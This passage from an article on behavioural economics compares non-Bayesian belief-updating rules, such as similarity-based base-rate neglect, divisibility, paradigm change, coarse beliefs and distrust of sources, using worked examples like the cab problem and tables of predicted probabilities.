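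|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, then unfavourable | 2 | 0.35 | 26% |
| Unfavourable, then favourable | 0.125 | 1.41 | 59% |
| Both together | – | 0.50 | 33% |
| Bayes' rule, in any order | – | 0.25 | 20% |

In the first row, the person takes the square root of 1/4, multiplies by 4 to get 2, then takes the square root of 2 and multiplies by 1/4. The order of the two signals determines whether the hypothesis ends up more or less probable than not. The latest signal always has full weight, the one before it has a weight of α, and the one before that α². After five signals, the original base rate has a weight of 1/32.

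Repeated flattening also limits confidence. If every signal favours the hypothesis by 4 to 1, the odds level off at 16 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent, because the square root of 16, multiplied by 4, is 16 again. Someone who judged many such signals together would become almost certain.

Cripps calls an updating rule divisible if breaking a body of evidence into parts never changes the final belief. The rules Cripps studies must also leave beliefs unchanged after an uninformative signal, ignore the names of signals, and allow people to reach any belief through exactly one set of relative likelihoods. Cripps proves that a person following any rule that meets these conditions converts the current belief into a "shadow prior", updates it by Bayes' rule, and then reverses the conversion.

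The similarity-based rule carries out the first two steps and leaves out the third. Its conversion raises the prior odds to the power α. To reverse this, the person would have to raise the result to the power 1/α:

[likelihood ratio × (prior odds)^α]^(1/α) = (likelihood ratio)^(1/α) × prior odds

The completed rule gives the base rate its full weight and exaggerates the evidence. For two hypotheses, it has the same form as diagnostic expectations, so after a single signal it ranks them as the similarity-based rule does. But at α = 0.5 it turns the two conflicting signals into factors of 16 and 1/16, which cancel in either order and return the person to odds of 1 to 4. An experimenter could therefore distinguish the two rules by presenting conflicting signals one at a time and asking only which hypothesis is more probable. Cripps also shows that the only rescaling of the likelihoods that makes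 a rule divisible is raising them to a power.

Without divisibility, a person who intends to ignore uninformative evidence may also fail to do so. Two signals that cancel each other are jointly uninformative, but processing them separately can leave the person with a new belief, as in the first two rows of the table. In the 2018 version of the paper, Cripps adds that a theory without divisibility is incomplete, because predicting a belief also requires a theory of how the person groups the evidence.

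Averages of the prior and the posterior have the same problem. In Cripps's example, someone waits for a bus without knowing whether the service is good or bad. Suppose the two are equally probable at first, and a minute passes without a bus 40 per cent of the time if the service is good and 80 per cent if it is bad. Someone who gives the prior and the Bayesian posterior equal weight, and updates every minute, puts the chance of a good service at 21 per cent after four minutes without a bus. Someone who uses the same rule but arrives after those four minutes, and updates once on hearing that no bus has come, puts it at 28 per cent. Bayes' rule gives 6 per cent in both cases.

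To get from divisible rules to Bayes' rule, Cripps requires that updating be continuous, that certainty stay certain, and that the initial belief lie within the range of possible new beliefs. The similarity-based rule violates the last condition. Suppose a hypothesis has a 20 per cent chance of being true, and a weak test has two possible results, one favouring the hypothesis by 5 to 4 and the other opposing it by 5 to 4. With α = 0.5, the person's belief rises to 38 per cent after the first result and to 29 per cent after the second. The person could know before the test that the hypothesis would seem more probable whatever the result.

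### Changing the model instead of the weights

In Ortoleva's *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2010), people use Bayes' rule until something happens that they considered too unlikely. They have several models of the world, each with some probability of being right, and act on the most probable one. If the news had a probability above a threshold under that model, they update within it. Otherwise they reconsider all the models in light of the news and adopt the one that is now most probable.

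A hypothetical investor gives a 90 per cent chance to a model in which a financial crisis happens in 1 per cent of years, and a 10 per cent chance to one in which it happens in 20 per cent. The investor's threshold is 5 per cent. When a crisis happens, the second model's probability rises to 69 per cent, so the investor adopts it. The investor's forecast of a crisis in the following year rises from 1 to 20 per cent. A Bayesian using both models would have raised the forecast from 3 to 14 per cent.

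The cab problem involves no such surprise, as the witness would say "blue" 29 per cent of the time. In Ortoleva's theory, a person with a threshold below that gives the correct answer. A person with a higher threshold may change models after quite ordinary news, and the theory then allows a much wider range of behaviour. In *Inertial Updating*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023) describe people who adopt whichever belief is closest to their prior among those consistent with the news, where each person may measure distance differently. They prove that this theory allows exactly the same behaviour as Ortoleva's, and that Grether's rule is a special case.

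The similarity-based rule on single states is therefore also a case, with full weight on the evidence and an exponent of α on the prior. One of Dominiak and colleagues' examples looks the same, but it raises the joint probability of each state and signal to the power α, so the evidence loses weight as well. The same choices could come from confusing two conditional probabilities, staying close to an old belief, or abandoning a model. We cannot tell these apart from choices alone, so the case for similarity has to rest partly on other evidence, such as ratings of resemblance.

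Dominiak and colleagues also consider a sender who designs a source of information to persuade someone. They find that the best design depends heavily on how the person distorts the likelihoods, but does not change qualitatively with how the person distorts the prior. The best general strategy would therefore be the same for a person who only neglects base rates as for a Bayesian.

In Jakobsen's model, people can hold only certain beliefs. They divide all possible beliefs into cells, work out which cell contains the Bayesian posterior, and adopt the belief that represents that cell. For example, someone might treat every probability below a third as 10 per cent, every probability above two-thirds as 90 per cent, and anything in between as 50 per cent. In the cab problem, this person would say 50 per cent whenever between 11 and 33 per cent of cabs were blue, and 90 per cent once the share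 rose above 33 per cent. Under the similarity-based rule, the answer rises smoothly with the base rate, so varying the base rate in small steps would distinguish the two rules.

According to Jakobsen, each axiom behind the coarse rule is slightly too weak to make the person Bayesian. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) cites an example by Jakobsen of a coarse updater who still places a higher value on more information.

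### News without likelihoods, and streaks

Bayes' rule requires people to know how likely each signal was under every hypothesis. In *Pseudo-Bayesian updating*, Zhao considers news of the form "event A is at least as likely as event B", for which people may not know these likelihoods. Unless they already believe the statement, they move probability from B to A and keep the proportions within each event. In the most cautious version, they move just enough to make the two events equally probable.

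Suppose people think a die is fair, and then learn that a one is at least as likely as a three, four and five combined. They raise the probability of a one from 1/6 to 1/3, lower those of three, four and five to 1/9 each, and leave those of two and six unchanged. If they next learn that a three is at least as likely as a one, they set both to 2/9, which makes the first statement false. In the opposite order, the statement about the three changes nothing, because they already think a three and a one are equally likely, and the other statement then makes it false. The later statement has more influence in both orders, as the latest news does when people flatten the prior repeatedly. But the rule in this example does not neglect base rates, because it agrees with Bayes' rule when the news is only that an event has happened.

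The law of small numbers is the mistaken belief that a small sample should closely resemble its source. Someone who holds it thinks a fair coin is due to land tails after three heads. Noor and Yang report that Noor and Payró (2026) formalise it as a belief in mean reversion, in which outcomes swing back towards their average.

The similarity-based rule cannot produce this belief about a coin that people know to be fair. After three heads, the correct conditional is 1/2 for both heads and tails on the next toss. The reversed conditional, the probability of three heads given the next result, is 1/8 for both. Heads and tails therefore have the same S for every α, so a theory of the whole heuristic would need a separate account of how people expect random sequences to behave.

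### Base-rate neglect as distrust

Noor and Yang's own model offers a rational explanation for some of the errors that the similarity-based rule attributes to confusion. People who do not fully trust a source give a weight of τ to the stated likelihoods and 1 − τ to an alternative theory of how the signals arise:

subjective likelihood = τ × stated likelihood + (1 − τ) × likelihood under the alternative

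In one of Noor and Yang's examples, a text message from a sibling's number asks for money. The recipient is more likely to suspect a scam if the sibling rarely texts. In general, people trust a source less after a message that an alternative, such as a scam, explains better. Noor and Yang also cite an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95 per cent of participants behaved as if they were not completely confident in the information they received.

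Distrust can produce what Noor and Yang call average base-rate neglect, in which probability shifts from probable hypotheses to improbable ones, on average over the signals the source actually sends. With two hypotheses and two signals, if beliefs never move in the wrong direction, this happens exactly when people suspect the source is more accurate than stated under both hypotheses.

In the cab problem, the court says the witness is right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who gives equal weight to this figure and to the theory that the witness is never wrong will act as if the accuracy were 90 per cent. They will put the chance of a blue cab at 61 per cent after hearing "blue" and at 2 per cent after hearing "green". The average, weighted by how often a witness with 80 per cent accuracy would give each report, is 19 per cent, above the base rate of 15 per cent.

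At α = 0.5, the similarity-based rule gives almost the same answer, 63 per cent, if people divide 100 per cent in proportion to S. But the two theories separate when the base rate changes:

| Share of blue cabs | Bayes' rule | Similarity, α = 0.5 | Suspects a perfect witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 48% | 32% |
| 15% | 41% | 63% | 61% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 90% |

Distrust changes the likelihood ratio but leaves the prior odds at full weight, so doubling the prior odds doubles the posterior odds. Under the similarity-based rule, doubling the prior odds multiplies the posterior odds by only 2^α.

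The answers about Dick favour the similarity rule in this respect. If the group told there were many engineers and the group told there were few had distrusted his description in the same way, their posterior odds would have differed by a factor of 5.4, as their prior odds did, but the median answer was 50 per cent in both groups. The similarity rule with α = 0.5 predicts 40 and 60 per cent, and both predictions move closer to 50 per cent as α approaches 0. Distrust could explain the result only if the groups had different alternative theories, or if they distrusted the stated numbers of engineers and lawyers, which the model takes as given.

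A second test is to make a signal rarer without changing the likelihood ratio. Suppose the witness reports only half of all cabs, whatever their colour, and so says "blue" for 40 per cent of blue cabs and 10 per cent of green ones. The table shows the probability that the cab is blue after a report of "blue". The suspicious people again give equal weight to the court's figures and to their own theory, in which the witness reports every cab and is either always right or says "blue" half the time regardless of colour.

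| Person | Every cab reported | Half the cabs reported |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 41% | 41% |
| Similarity, α = 0.5 | 63% | 63% |
| Suspects a perfect witness | 61% | 71% |
| Suspects a useless witness | 25% | 21% |

Saeed's result conflicts with this form of the similarity-based rule. According to Noor and Yang, participants changed their beliefs less, on average, when the signal was rarer under both hypotheses. That supports the kind of distrust in the bottom row, where the alternative is a source that reveals nothing. Noor and Yang prove that such an alternative makes people underreact to information and cannot produce average base-rate neglect.
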